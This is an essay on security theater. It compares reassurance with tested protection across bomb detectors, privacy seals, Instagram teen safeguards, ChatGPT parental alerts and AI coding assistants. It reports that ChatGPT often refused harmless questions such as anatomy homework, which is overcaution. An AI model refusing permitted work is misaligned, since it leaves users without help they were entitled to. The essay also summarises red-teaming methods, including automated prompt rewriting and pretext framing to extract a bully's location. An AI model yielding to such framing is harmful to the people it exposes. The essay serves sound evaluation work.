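On February 14, 2010, Thailand's science ministry ran a blind trial of a British-made bomb detector. Reuters' *Government halts purchase of British-made bomb detector* (2010) reports that testers put explosives in one of four boxes and asked the operator to find them, 20 times. The operator succeeded four times. Guessing would succeed five times on average, and four or fewer times in about 41 percent of such trials, so the result looks just like guessing. If the device had pointed to the right box 70 percent of the time, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about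 six in a million.

The prime minister stopped further purchases, but the armed forces went on using the detectors they had. In 2012 the defence minister, who had been responsible for buying some for the air force, argued that the opinions of the men who used the GT200 in the field should count along with the ministry's blind tests. He was in effect proposing a satisfaction survey as further evidence. The Bangkok Post (2012) reported his argument in an opinion column that dismissed the detector as an expensive fake.

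A Mexican experiment offers a good explanation of how soldiers with years of experience could be so wrong. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís (2013), in *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector*, describe a test that a judge ordered during a drug trial. The physicists had two army operators search for more than 1,600 stimulant pills and four bullets, which soldiers had supposedly found with a GT200. The sample was hidden in one of eight identical boxes in an old ballroom. One of the operators chose where the boxes stood, and both signed a statement that the conditions were suitable and that the device should be able to find the sample.

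In the first stage, everybody watched a soldier hide the sample in one of eight boxes. The operator then found it with the GT200 four times out of four. Guessing would do that about once in 4,000 tries. In the second stage, a coin toss decided which box to use, and the operator was out of the room while the sample was hidden. The operators found it three times out of 20. Guessing would do at least that well about 46 percent of the time.

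The device therefore appeared to work when the operator already knew the answer. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís conclude that operators tilt it toward where they expect to find something, perhaps without realizing it. A soldier at a checkpoint who already suspects a car will probably see the antenna swing toward it. If the car contains a bomb, the soldier remembers a success. If the antenna stays still and the car drives on, usually nobody learns what was in it.

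The operators also had an explanation for every failure, blaming tiredness, the stairs, and marijuana fumes from an envelope. One suggested that the device should be used with a dog, and the testers replied that they weren't testing the dog. A real flaw in the experiment was that the two men swapped roles every five searches and so learned how badly the test was going. That may have upset them, but it couldn't have helped them predict the coin tosses.

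False confidence in the GT200 did harm besides wasting money. The Bangkok Post's *Government bombs out* reports that some Thai troops worried the army's reliance on the device's readings was endangering them. Innocent people also suffered. Human Rights Watch's *Thailand stop using discredited explosives detector* (2010) cites civil rights lawyers' estimate that soldiers had made about 10 percent of their arrests of suspected insurgents since 2007 based on a GT200 reading.

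### Seals of approval on websites

In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified other companies' privacy practices for a fee. Most visitors couldn't check what a site did with their email address, so they had some reason to want an expert to check for them. Some evidence suggests the seal reassured people. One TRUSTe customer reported more registrations after displaying the seal, though TRUSTe picked that example for its marketing.

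*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most popular websites. SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically, supplied the data on how the sites behaved. Its software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the sites' programs on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware.

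| Sites | Untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 50 of 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 13,148 of 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 3 of 287 | 1.0% |

These numbers give a likelihood ratio of about 0.45 for the TRUSTe seal, since about 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have become slightly less confident in it after seeing the seal. The odds that the site was trustworthy fell from about 39 to 1 to about 17 to 1, so the great majority of certified sites were still trustworthy.

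Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. Dubious sites have more to gain from looking respectable, so they will apply for a seal and get it if the certifier doesn't check carefully. TRUSTe relied heavily on applicants' own descriptions of their practices and took payment from the companies it certified. BBBOnLine, a rival program, checked applicants more thoroughly and seems to have done better, although three bad sites out of 287 are too few to rule out luck. BBBOnLine was also slow and later closed its privacy program to new applicants, which may mean that a strict seal is hard to sell.

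There are good objections to the study. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he discloses. SiteAdvisor also marked sites down for things that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending a lot of email. TRUSTe (2006) made a similar complaint about an earlier version of the study. It added that 12 percent of applicants failed to get certified, and that all those who succeeded had to change something first. It also said that one of the four bad sites Edelman had singled out was on TRUSTe's list only because of a database error.

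The objection about different standards is partly valid, because TRUSTe could correctly certify a site that kept every promise in its privacy policy but sent its users a lot of junk mail. But visitors who took the seal as a sign of a decent site were relying on something it didn't certify. Edelman also considered whether certified sites failed more often because they were more complicated, with more forms and downloads to test. When he looked only at sites that had these features, the seal was still associated with worse behavior.

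In 2014 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it promised between 2006 and 2013. Visitors to a website could not tell from its seal whether that year's check had been done. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

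### When reassurance is worth paying for

Schneier, who made his name partly by attacking security theater, has also defended it. He visited a hospital where every newborn wore an electronic ankle bracelet that set off an alarm at the door. About 233 babies had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, out of some four million births a year, so the risk was about one in 375,000. Schneier concluded that the bracelets were there mainly to calm mothers while doctors took their babies away for tests, and that this was a good reason to have them. He made a similar argument about tamper-resistant medicine packaging, which arrived after poisonings in the 1980s. Someone with a syringe could still poison the contents, but the packaging brought people's fear closer to the tiny actual risk.

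The argument for security theater works when people are more afraid than they should be, the measure costs little, and the reassurance doesn't lead them to drop a precaution they need. A nurse who stops checking visitors because the babies wear security bracelets has made the ward less safe. Somebody must also already know how large the risk is. Schneier could call the mothers' fear of abduction excessive because there were decades of figures on it. A company whose chatbot might help someone make a weapon can't use this defense to avoid testing, because without tests it doesn't know whether its customers worry too much or too little.

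Feeling safe can make people safer. A reader who commented on Schneier's 2008 essay gave the example of a neighborhood with a bad reputation. People avoid it because they feel unsafe, and the empty streets make it more dangerous. If something persuades them to come back, the crowds provide real protection. Reassuring air travelers may have had a similar effect after the attacks of September 11, 2001, since driving long distances instead of flying has its own dangers.

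Schneier seems to have become less fond of security theater. In 2007 he thought it was probably right to station National Guard troops with unloaded guns in airports after the September 11 attacks, because this reassured a nervous public. By 2009 he listed the same troops as an example of security theater and argued that leaders should reassure people by behaving calmly themselves. Even in 2007 he wrote that security theater is usually a bad trade-off, and that politicians and companies mostly use it to avoid the hard work of making people safer.

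### When appearances deter

The other common defense is that visible measures frighten attackers away. Suppose a thief could steal goods worth $2,000 and regards getting caught as a loss of $40,000. Stealing is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below about 4.8 percent. If a camera on the wall raises the thief's estimate of that chance from 2 percent to 10 percent, the thief will stay away whether or not the camera works.

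Fake cameras can protect a shop as long as thieves can't easily tell which cameras are fake and a failed theft would have serious consequences for them. It also helps if they are willing to rob someone else instead, although that moves the theft to a neighbor. Schneier makes this objection to guarding particular targets against terrorists. If a government spends billions defending trains and the terrorists bomb a shopping mall instead, the money is wasted.

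Airport screening can deter attackers even if it is poor at detection, because getting caught has such serious consequences for them. A checkpoint that misses 80 percent of smugglers still catches one in five, so a group that sends three people has about a 49 percent chance of losing at least one. Many plotters would find that risk unacceptable. Covert tests don't measure this deterrent effect, and none of the public figures show how many attacks it has prevented.

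The Thai sergeant and the defence minister both said having the GT200 was better than having nothing. It might have been, for a while, if insurgents had believed in it and soldiers had kept searching cars by hand. But an insurgent needed only one successful trip through a checkpoint, or one newspaper report of the blind trial, to learn that the device could not detect bombs.

Looking secure deters attackers much less when the target is a chatbot, because they can probe it with little effort. Someone who types a forbidden question and gets a refusal has lost a minute and learned something about the filter. A "Protected" badge will put off some curious pupils, but it won't deter anyone willing to spend an afternoon testing the chatbot. Developers can make probing riskier by closing the accounts of people who keep trying, or by reporting them. They have to carry out these threats, however, because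 attackers will soon discover if they don't.

### Red-teaming as theater

Adversarial testing of AI, or red-teaming, can be theater too. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) raised this concern when governments and companies were promoting red-teaming as an answer to worries about AI. The US executive order on AI then in force mentioned it eight times. The researchers examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming was, who should do it, what to assume attackers could do or what testers should publish.

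In six exercises that tested AI models for harmful behavior, some experts tested a model for six or seven months before its release, while crowdworkers and visitors to public events typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task. People in a hurry tended to return to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, so the harder kinds could go untested. Only three of the exercises led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behavior, and the full cost was not disclosed for any of them. Testers found problems in all six exercises, but no exercise led to a decision to withhold the model.

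Feffer and colleagues concluded that calling red-teaming, as publicly defined, a cure for every risk "verges on security theater." They thought it did more to calm regulators than to solve a defined problem. However, in every case they studied, red-teamers found harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and the researchers acknowledged that companies might be doing good work in private. Their objection was that "we red-teamed it" could describe half an hour of casual prompting or half a year of expert attacks, and the public could not tell which.

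Their evidence comes from 2024 and earlier. In some later tests, groups such as AISI and FAR.AI reported how many hours an attack took or how much it cost, which addresses part of the complaint.

### A test for theater

*Beyond Fear* gives five questions for judging any security measure, which the Berkman Klein Center reproduces. They ask what needs protecting, what threatens it, how well the measure reduces the threat, what new risks it creates and what it costs. Security theater fails on the third question, so that question needs a precise test. A useful one is to compare the measure with a convincing imitation, as doctors compare a drug with a sugar pill, and also with no measure at all.

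Suppose three similar groups of 1,000 pupils use the school's chatbot for a term, and the school counts how often pupils obtain instructions they shouldn't have:

| What pupils see | What is running | Forbidden answers |
|---|---|---|
| No badge | No filter | 200 |
| "Protected" badge | No filter | 180 |
| "Protected" badge | Filter | 60 |

In this invented example, the badge prevents 20 forbidden answers by deterring pupils, and the filter blocks another 120. If the last row also showed 180, the filter would be useless and the school would be relying entirely on deterrence, which probably wouldn't last. If all three rows showed 200 and parents still felt better, both the badge and the filter would be security theater.

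A school shouldn't leave real pupils unprotected to get these numbers. Hired testers can make the attempts instead, with and without the filter. This comparison can't measure deterrence, because testers attack regardless of what they see.

In practice, then, someone who suspects a guardrail of being theater can ask its owner:

1. Which harm does it prevent, and who would cause that harm?
2. How much more often do attackers succeed when the guardrail is off and everything else looks the same?
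3. Could the people or systems under test tell that it was a test, as the airport officers could when they recognized the bag?
4. What did the owner change the last time a test went badly?
5. Which other precautions have people dropped because they trust it?

The GT200 fails on the second question, since operators did no better with it than by guessing. The current answer for US airport screening is classified, so nobody outside the government can say how much protection it provides. Outsiders also can't say how much protection a guardrail provides when its owner has published only approval ratings. It may be theater or excellent, and "untested" is the accurate description until someone tests it.

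## Parents' approval of child-safety tools compared with tests of the tools

In the spring of 2025, a polling firm asked parents what they thought of Instagram's Teen Accounts, and outside testers began trying to get around the accounts' restrictions. Meta, Instagram's owner, introduced these restrictions in September 2024 and applies them automatically to users under 18. Because they are a social media measure rather than a chatbot filter, the results apply to AI guardrails only by analogy. Some restrictions are fixed rules, such as making accounts private and muting notifications at night. Others rely on software to classify posts as too sensitive for teenagers, or to estimate whether someone who gave an adult's birthday is actually under 18.

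### What 94 percent of parents approved of

Between February 28 and March 7, 2025, Ipsos (2025) surveyed 2,005 American parents of teenagers for Meta. All of the parents had heard of Instagram. When Ipsos asked how helpful Teen Accounts are for parents, 52 percent answered "very helpful" and 42 percent "somewhat helpful." In its summary, Ipsos combined the two and reported that nearly all the parents, 94 percent, perceived Teen Accounts as helpful.

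Many of these parents can't have been describing their own experience. Before the survey, 33 percent had not heard of Teen Accounts or weren't sure whether they had, and 22 percent said their teenager didn't use Instagram. Only 6 percent of the sample called Teen Accounts unhelpful. Even if all of them were among the 33 percent, at least 27 percent of the sample must have approved of something they had just learned about or only vaguely remembered.

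Before asking parents how helpful Teen Accounts were, Ipsos had them all read a short description of the product as having "built-in protections that limit who can contact teens and the content they see." The description then listed the protections, including restrictions on messages and sensitive content. Parents who believed the description had little reason to call the product unhelpful. The survey also had no "don't know" option for parents who doubted it.

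Most of the questions were also hypothetical. Ipsos asked whether Teen Accounts "would make it easier or harder" to help a teenager have positive experiences, and how helpful four protections "would be." It didn't ask whether the parent's own teenager had a Teen Account, whether the restrictions had ever stopped anything, or whether anything had gone wrong. The 94 percent therefore measures how much parents like what Meta promised. Ipsos deserves some credit for publishing the full questionnaire, which lets readers check what it asked.

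A second survey makes the point more clearly. In September 2025, Ipsos told 1,000 parents about changes that were "coming to Instagram Teen Accounts." Meta would base its content rules on PG-13 movie ratings and add a stricter optional setting called Limited Content. This time 95 percent said the new settings would be helpful for parents. None of them could have known how well the settings worked, because Meta had not introduced them yet. The parents would have given the same answers whether the settings later turned out to be excellent or useless, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. (It could be slightly higher if parents have a good sense of how competent Meta is.)

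The surveys are decent evidence of what parents want. In the second survey, 80 percent of parents said they were likely to choose Limited Content for their teenager, which suggests demand for stricter settings. Meta could compare that figure with the share of parents who later chose it.

### Testing the tools with controlled accounts

Arturo Béjar, who led engineering for child safety at Facebook until 2015, first tested Instagram's safety tools in March 2025. He tested them again in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research project at New York University and Northeastern University. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* reported the results in September.

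Meta's website listed 53 entries about Instagram's safety features. The testers left out four that they didn't consider safety features and two that they could have tested only by uploading harmful content. For the other 47, they wrote scenarios based on what Meta said each feature did. They then acted out the scenarios with accounts they controlled:

- a teenager's account with all the default settings;
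- a parent's account that supervised the teenager's;
- accounts of adults and other teenagers who tried to contact or harass the teenager.

The scenarios involved ordinary use, a teenager trying to escape the restrictions, or a hostile outsider trying to get past them. The testers tried the accounts immediately after creating them and again two weeks later, and recorded their screens.

They graded each feature red, yellow or green. Red meant Meta had removed the feature, or a user could get around it by accident or with less than three minutes of effort. Yellow meant the feature worked but had an important limitation, for example that users had to switch it on or that it reduced harm without preventing it. A green feature had to work, prevent harm, be on by default and make the platform safer for other users too.

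| Area | Entries | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate contact and conduct | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent on Instagram | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks, Teen Accounts and parental controls | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 47 | 30 | 9 | 8 |

In March, the testers found that an adult could start a private chat with a teenager who didn't follow them by commenting on the teenager's Instagram Story, although Meta had announced four years earlier that it was preventing such chats. At about the same time, 94 percent of parents told Ipsos that restricting who can message teenagers would be helpful. The parents were right that such a restriction would help, but their answers had no bearing on whether Instagram's restriction worked.

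Meta had fixed this problem by April. In the summer tests, however, Instagram still recommended adult strangers for the teenager to follow, and adults could message any teenager who followed them. Instagram could therefore suggest these connections itself and still keep its promise that teenagers only get messages from people they are connected with.

Another feature is meant to ask people to reconsider before they post a hurtful comment. The testers posted two insults, one of which Meta had used as an example when it announced the feature, and neither produced a warning. Even two misses are evidence that the feature is unreliable, because if it caught nine out of ten such comments, independently each time, it would miss both only about 1% of the time.

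Search protections also failed when the testers misspelled a search for "starve myself." Instagram suggested accounts with eating-disorder content, even though on the same screen Meta's AI assistant had correctly identified the search as being about eating disorders.

Some features worked as Meta described. A teenager needed a parent's approval to make a private account public, and the Restrict feature limited contact with a bully without notifying the bully.

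### Is "8 out of 47" a fair score?

Fairplay says that only about one in five of the tools worked effectively and as described, which makes them sound worse than their grades do. Under the rubric, a feature that does exactly what Meta describes can still get a yellow if users have to find it and switch it on. Of the 47 entries, 17 got a green or a yellow, meaning they worked at least partly. Ease of use matters for safety, but a reader who sees "8 out of 47" may assume that the other 39 were broken.

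The red grade also covers different problems. Nine of the features never activated in the tests and appeared to have been discontinued. The testers attribute another 20 red grades to easy circumvention, which accounts for 29 of the 30 they report. Meta deserves criticism for still listing discontinued features, but a discontinued feature isn't a failed defense. Without those nine, 21 of the remaining 38 entries are red, which is still more than half.

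The 47 entries aren't 47 separate tools either. One is the announcement that Teen Accounts were coming to the European Union, which the testers note added no new safety features. Another is the launch of Teen Accounts as a whole, so the testers graded the package as well as its parts. A third is a button for resetting recommendations, which the testers did not press. Individual results, such as the finding that an adult could message a teenager, are better evidence than the total.

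Fairplay, the Molly Rose Foundation and ParentsSOS, three of the groups behind the publication, campaign for stricter regulation of social media. Béjar is a Meta whistleblower who has since testified in a New Mexico lawsuit against the company. These groups and Béjar had reasons to look hard for failures and to describe them in strong language. Cybersecurity for Democracy took no part in the sections that call for new laws. Anyone with a few phones could repeat most of the tests, so readers don't have to rely on the testers' neutrality.

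Meta replied that the report misrepresents its tools. It had made a more specific objection to an earlier test by *The Wall Street Journal*, calling it "an artificial experiment" that didn't match how teenagers use Instagram. This is a good objection to any claim about how often teenagers come to harm. Fairplay says it makes no such claim about harmful content in Instagram's feeds, although it speculates that the gap in the messaging restrictions could have led to tens or hundreds of thousands of risky interactions. The objection is much weaker as a defense of the tools, because Meta had promised that adult strangers couldn't message teenagers, and one successful message was enough to show that they could.

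The grades also don't measure how well the tools would resist a determined attacker. Three minutes is a very low standard, since a groomer may be willing to spend a whole evening trying to get around them.

### Data that could settle the dispute

Meta has most of the information that outsiders lack. Fairplay asks it to publish how many teenagers saw unwanted sexual or self-harm content in the previous seven days, how often they saw it and how bad it was. It also asks how many conversations teenagers have with adults they don't follow, what share of teenagers who experience something harmful manage to report it, and how often Meta acts on the reports. Meta could supply the figures on unwanted content from its own surveys of users' experiences.

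These figures would show how much harm remains, but Meta would need a comparison to show how much Teen Accounts had prevented. It introduced them in the European Union months later than in the United States, so it could compare how teenagers' reported experiences changed in each place during those months. For smaller features, such as comment warnings, it could randomly delay the launch for some users and publish the difference between the two groups.

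Meta publishes regular enforcement reports that estimate how common rule-breaking content is. In a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general brought over harm to children, the state's First Judicial District Court found these reports insufficient to inform the public of the risks to young users (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, August 6, 2026). An expert witness had testified that the reports measure Meta's ability to detect problems, not how common the problems really are. If Meta's software fails to recognize a grooming message, such a report could look better as a result.

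### What the New Mexico court ordered

The court ordered Meta to keep its Teen Account features for users under 18 in New Mexico for five years and made some of them stricter. Under Meta's rules, only teenagers under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen the default settings, but the order requires it for everyone under 18 except emancipated minors. Meta must also ensure that adults can't message teenagers they aren't connected with, and must not recommend teenagers' accounts to those adults. The order does not ban recommending adults' accounts to teenagers, which was the route Béjar and his colleagues described.

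Judge Bryan Biedscheid wrote that Meta had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during the lawsuit. But an order to keep a feature doesn't show that the feature works. Meta must report to the court twice a year on its compliance, and it could comply fully without anyone learning whether teenagers were safer. The state had asked for an independent child safety monitor, but Biedscheid refused because its proposals were vague about what the monitor would measure and which standards would apply.

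Two other parts of the order may produce better evidence. Meta must continue to give qualified researchers access to its data, and university review boards, rather than Meta, decide who qualifies. Meta must also improve its rate of detecting new child sexual abuse material by at least 5 percent over the five years. This target is numerical, but a detection rate is hard to interpret without a good estimate of how much material the company missed.

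Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, say it is unresolved how effective the ordered measures would be. Meta said it would appeal.

The order also bars Meta's AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualized conversations with users under 18. Biedscheid noted that Meta had presented plenty of evidence of teenagers getting around its age checks, yet had expressed "exasperated surprise" that people didn't use its chatbots as instructed. He thought Meta should reasonably expect some users to misuse them, maliciously or out of mischief.

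### Testing ChatGPT's alerts to parents

Parents may never see a teenager's conversations with a chatbot, which makes the self-harm alerts in ChatGPT's parental controls especially important to them.

Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, tested the alerts in two stages. First, they had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write opening questions in the voice of a child or teenager, and a program rewrote each question up to 15 times to try to get an inappropriate answer from OpenAI's model. Then people typed the resulting prompts into ChatGPT from a child's account with parental controls on, while the researchers watched the linked parent's email inbox.

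The prompts covered seven kinds of risk. No alerts arrived for four of them: privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware. Alerts arrived some of the time for the other three, most often for physical harm and less often for pornography and health questions. In one example, a child wanted to build a big firecracker for a science project and said Dad would supervise. The parent got an alert four minutes later. In another, a child asked where an online bully lived, then claimed to be planning a surprise birthday party for a friend. ChatGPT gave some guidance about public records, and the parent got no alert.

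The zeros don't prove that the alert system was broken. OpenAI had described alerts about self-harm, not fraud or malware, and Ersoz and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may have excluded those subjects on purpose. They also don't give the number of sessions, so the zeros may come from only a few tries. The test does show that parents shouldn't assume all is well because they haven't received an alert. Ersoz and colleagues make the same point about families who depend only on the emails.

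ChatGPT's answers performed better than its alerts. The version then in use gave few inappropriate answers, mostly about health and sexual content, and did better than two older models. But it often refused harmless questions, such as those about anatomy homework or avoiding hackers. Parents weren't notified of these refusals either, so they could be unaware of both risky conversations and blocked homework.

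An AI model wrote the prompts, and no child development specialist checked whether they sounded like real children. Another OpenAI model judged most of the answers, which could have made the results too favorable, though people reviewed all the answers it flagged and a tenth of those it passed.

OpenAI had warned from the start that people can get around its guardrails. In August 2026, it announced a new version, ChatGPT for Teens, with added alerts about disordered eating, and promised to publish evaluations for users under 18 along with its new models. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, responded the same day with questions. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky welcomed the commitments but asked how often the system failed to send an alert, how long alerts took to arrive and how many families had linked their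 accounts. They also asked how well OpenAI could identify teenagers who were logged out or had lied about their age. They warned that alerts that come too rarely or too late may give parents "a false sense of safety."

Common Sense Media's own tests answered some of these questions in October. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers used more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and got no alerts. ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual roleplay, as OpenAI had advertised, but the institute still rated it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

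Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives a different count, presumably because it includes other accounts. One conversation can contain many prompts, and a parent doesn't need a separate alert for each, so two out of 450 isn't the share of dangerous conversations that the system caught. But no alerts for a dozen accounts with explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders would be a serious failure by OpenAI's own standard.

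OpenAI disputed the findings, saying that the testing didn't reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). Tech Times UK reported that the company also defended its process for linking accounts. OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by examining what happened on the test accounts. Its software may have missed the conversations, its staff may have reviewed them and decided against an alert, or the alerts may have been sent but not delivered. Each failure would need a different fix, and a parent waiting for an email couldn't tell which had occurred.

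However well an alert system detects danger, it can't notify parents who haven't linked an account. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* explains that teenagers without a linked parent still get the restricted version of ChatGPT, but their parents get no notifications. If 20 percent of teenagers in danger had a linked parent and the system sent an alert in half of those cases, parents would hear about one case in ten. To work out the real figure, outsiders would need to know how many families have linked accounts and how often the alerts fail.

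## Experiments that measured both how secure people felt and how secure they were

The parents who approved of Instagram's Teen Accounts and the testers who got around the accounts' restrictions were different people. Comparing their results can't show whether the most reassured parents had the best-protected children. To learn that, researchers have to measure both how secure people feel and how secure those same people are.

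Suppose 100 programmers each write a login page, 80 say their page is secure, and 50 of the pages are secure. These totals don't show whether the confident programmers did better than the doubtful ones. If the confident programmers wrote all 50 secure pages, 62.5 percent of them succeeded and none of the doubtful ones did. But if all 20 doubtful programmers wrote secure pages, only 30 of the 80 confident ones did (37.5 percent).

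Researchers can also randomly assign tools to people and check whether a tool that raises confidence raises security too. Programmers are convenient subjects because reviewers can count the flaws in their code.

### Programmers with AI assistants

For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues had 47 people, mostly students, solve short programming problems. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and 14 worked without one. On four of the five tasks analyzed, the assisted group wrote secure answers less often. In a database task, 36 percent of the assisted group and 7 percent of the unassisted group left their code open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something like a name. Yet on all five tasks, the assisted group rated the security of its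 answers higher, on average, than the unassisted group rated its own.

The evidence that the assistant made code less secure is weaker than these percentages suggest. The 7 percent is one person out of 14. When the researchers combined the tasks and adjusted for experience and training, the assistant's effect on security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). With the same adjustments and a correction for multiple tests, the effect was not statistically significant on any single task.

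More recent experiments have used professional developers. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 of them two Java tasks. The tasks were to connect securely to a server and to get a user's permission to count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox. Each developer did one task with the assistant GitHub Copilot and the other without AI, knowing that the researchers would evaluate security. Two reviewers inspected every solution that worked or nearly worked and found none fully secure.

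After each task, the developers said how much they agreed that they had solved it securely. Each row below covers 22 developers, and those not counted in the last two columns were neutral.

| Task | Working programs | Agreed it was secure | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server connection, no AI | 22 | 17 | 3 |
| Server connection, Copilot | 22 | 14 | 1 |
| Gmail, no AI | 10 | 14 | 5 |
| Gmail, Copilot | 20 | 17 | 2 |

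In 62 of the 88 answers, developers said their solution was secure, and in 11 they said it wasn't. In the third row, 14 developers said they had solved the task securely, but only 10 had a working program, so at least four of the 14 said this about a program that didn't fully work.

"Fully secure" is a demanding standard, and a developer who had met most of the requirements might reasonably have agreed with the statement. But many of the flaws were basic. None of the 44 connection programs checked that the server's certificate, a kind of digital identity card, belonged to the intended server. An attacker with a genuine certificate for another site could therefore intercept the connection. Thirty-seven of the programs also used an outdated version of the security protocol or didn't specify a version.

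Because every program the reviewers checked had flaws, the study can't show whether confident developers wrote safer code than those with doubts. The number of flaws may also be out of date, since Copilot ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. But the study does show that most of these professionals failed to recognize insecure code, with or without AI.

Participants would have learned more from a quick review than from their own impressions. The researchers went back to 38 saved Copilot sessions and asked Copilot to improve the code based on security best practices. It fixed 13 of the 14 protocol flaws but only 42 percent of the missing certificate checks, and it overlooked several flaws in the Gmail programs.

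*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample and a graded measure of security. The researchers hired 159 freelance developers to write parts of a small web application in which users register, log in and save links. A third of the developers used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. Each working program could earn up to five points, one for storing passwords safely and one for avoiding each of four common vulnerabilities.

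| Average score | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated: the program works (out of 7) | 6.32 | 6.80 | 6.64 |
| Self-rated: the program is secure (out of 7) | 5.23 | 5.41 | 5.48 |
| Measured security (out of 5) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |

All three groups rated their security well above the middle of the scale, but the average program earned only about two points out of five. The two scales aren't equivalent, so these scores can't be compared directly. Still, about 95 percent of the programs were open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. Only four participants mentioned doing anything to prevent this attack.

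Self-rated and measured security both rise from left to right in the table, which might mean that the developers had a faint sense of how secure their programs were. But the differences in measured security weren't statistically significant, and three pairs of averages are very weak evidence. Jost and colleagues also used a standard questionnaire to measure each developer's confidence in their own security skills. This confidence didn't predict how secure a developer's program was, after adjustment for experience, workload and the tool used.

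People's stated worry about security can be as uninformative as their stated confidence. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers, then watched 14 of them do a coding task with Gemini. In the interviews, most said they didn't fully trust AI with security-sensitive work, and they typically rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. In the coding task, hardly any mentioned security in their first prompt (the paper says none in one place and implies two in another). Only two noticed a security problem that the task description hadn't pointed out. One saw immediately that the AI's code for editing profiles accepted whatever user ID the request contained, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained.

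The engineers may be more careful in their jobs, because here they had no real product to protect and the task descriptions deliberately didn't mention security. One said that the code he accepted in the session wouldn't satisfy him at work. But the engineers had just discussed security in an interview, which should have put it on their minds, and a survey of their attitudes would have made them look like cautious users.

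### A case where low confidence matched low security

An earlier study, *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2024), gives some support to self-assessment. Its 25 participants, nearly all students, each wrote two programs in C, one with Copilot and one without. The easier program signed a user in, and the harder one carried out a list of transactions. The researchers scored each program's security from 0 to 100.

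On the harder problem, the median score was 54 with Copilot and 42 without. Participants without Copilot also tended to be less confident that their solution was secure, so lower confidence loosely corresponded to lower security. On the easier problem, Asare and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two.

Only 18 people submitted a valid solution to the harder problem, and the difference in scores wasn't statistically significant. People with an assistant were more confident both in Perry and colleagues' experiment, where they wrote less secure code, and on Asare and colleagues' harder problem, where their code was, if anything, more secure. The match between confidence and security on the harder problem could also have arisen because having help makes people feel secure whether or not the help is good, and in this case it happened to be good.

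Participants' views of Copilot were less informative. Sixteen of the 25 gave it the highest rating for helpfulness, although it made no significant difference to security on either problem. It did save them time, so they had good reason to call it helpful.

### Trusting the explanation that helps less

The same question arises when people use an AI's advice to make decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether the fat content was above a certain percentage. A simulated AI recommended an answer to each of 24 questions and was wrong on six.

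The main group of 65 people saw two kinds of explanation, each for half of the questions. One showed four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognized. Most people preferred the AI that listed ingredients (63 percent), trusted it more (65 percent) and found it more helpful (68 percent).

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
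| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The kind of explanation made no significant difference when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse with the kind they preferred. Because the AI was right three quarters of the time, overall accuracy was about the same with both kinds, and most people had little reason to notice the difference. Ratings of guardrails have a similar weakness if two guardrails behave alike in ordinary use and differ only under attack.

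People's ratings correctly indicated that explanations helped, but not which kind was safer. Those who saw explanations of either kind found the AI more helpful than those who saw only its recommendations, and they also answered more questions correctly (74 percent compared with 68 percent).

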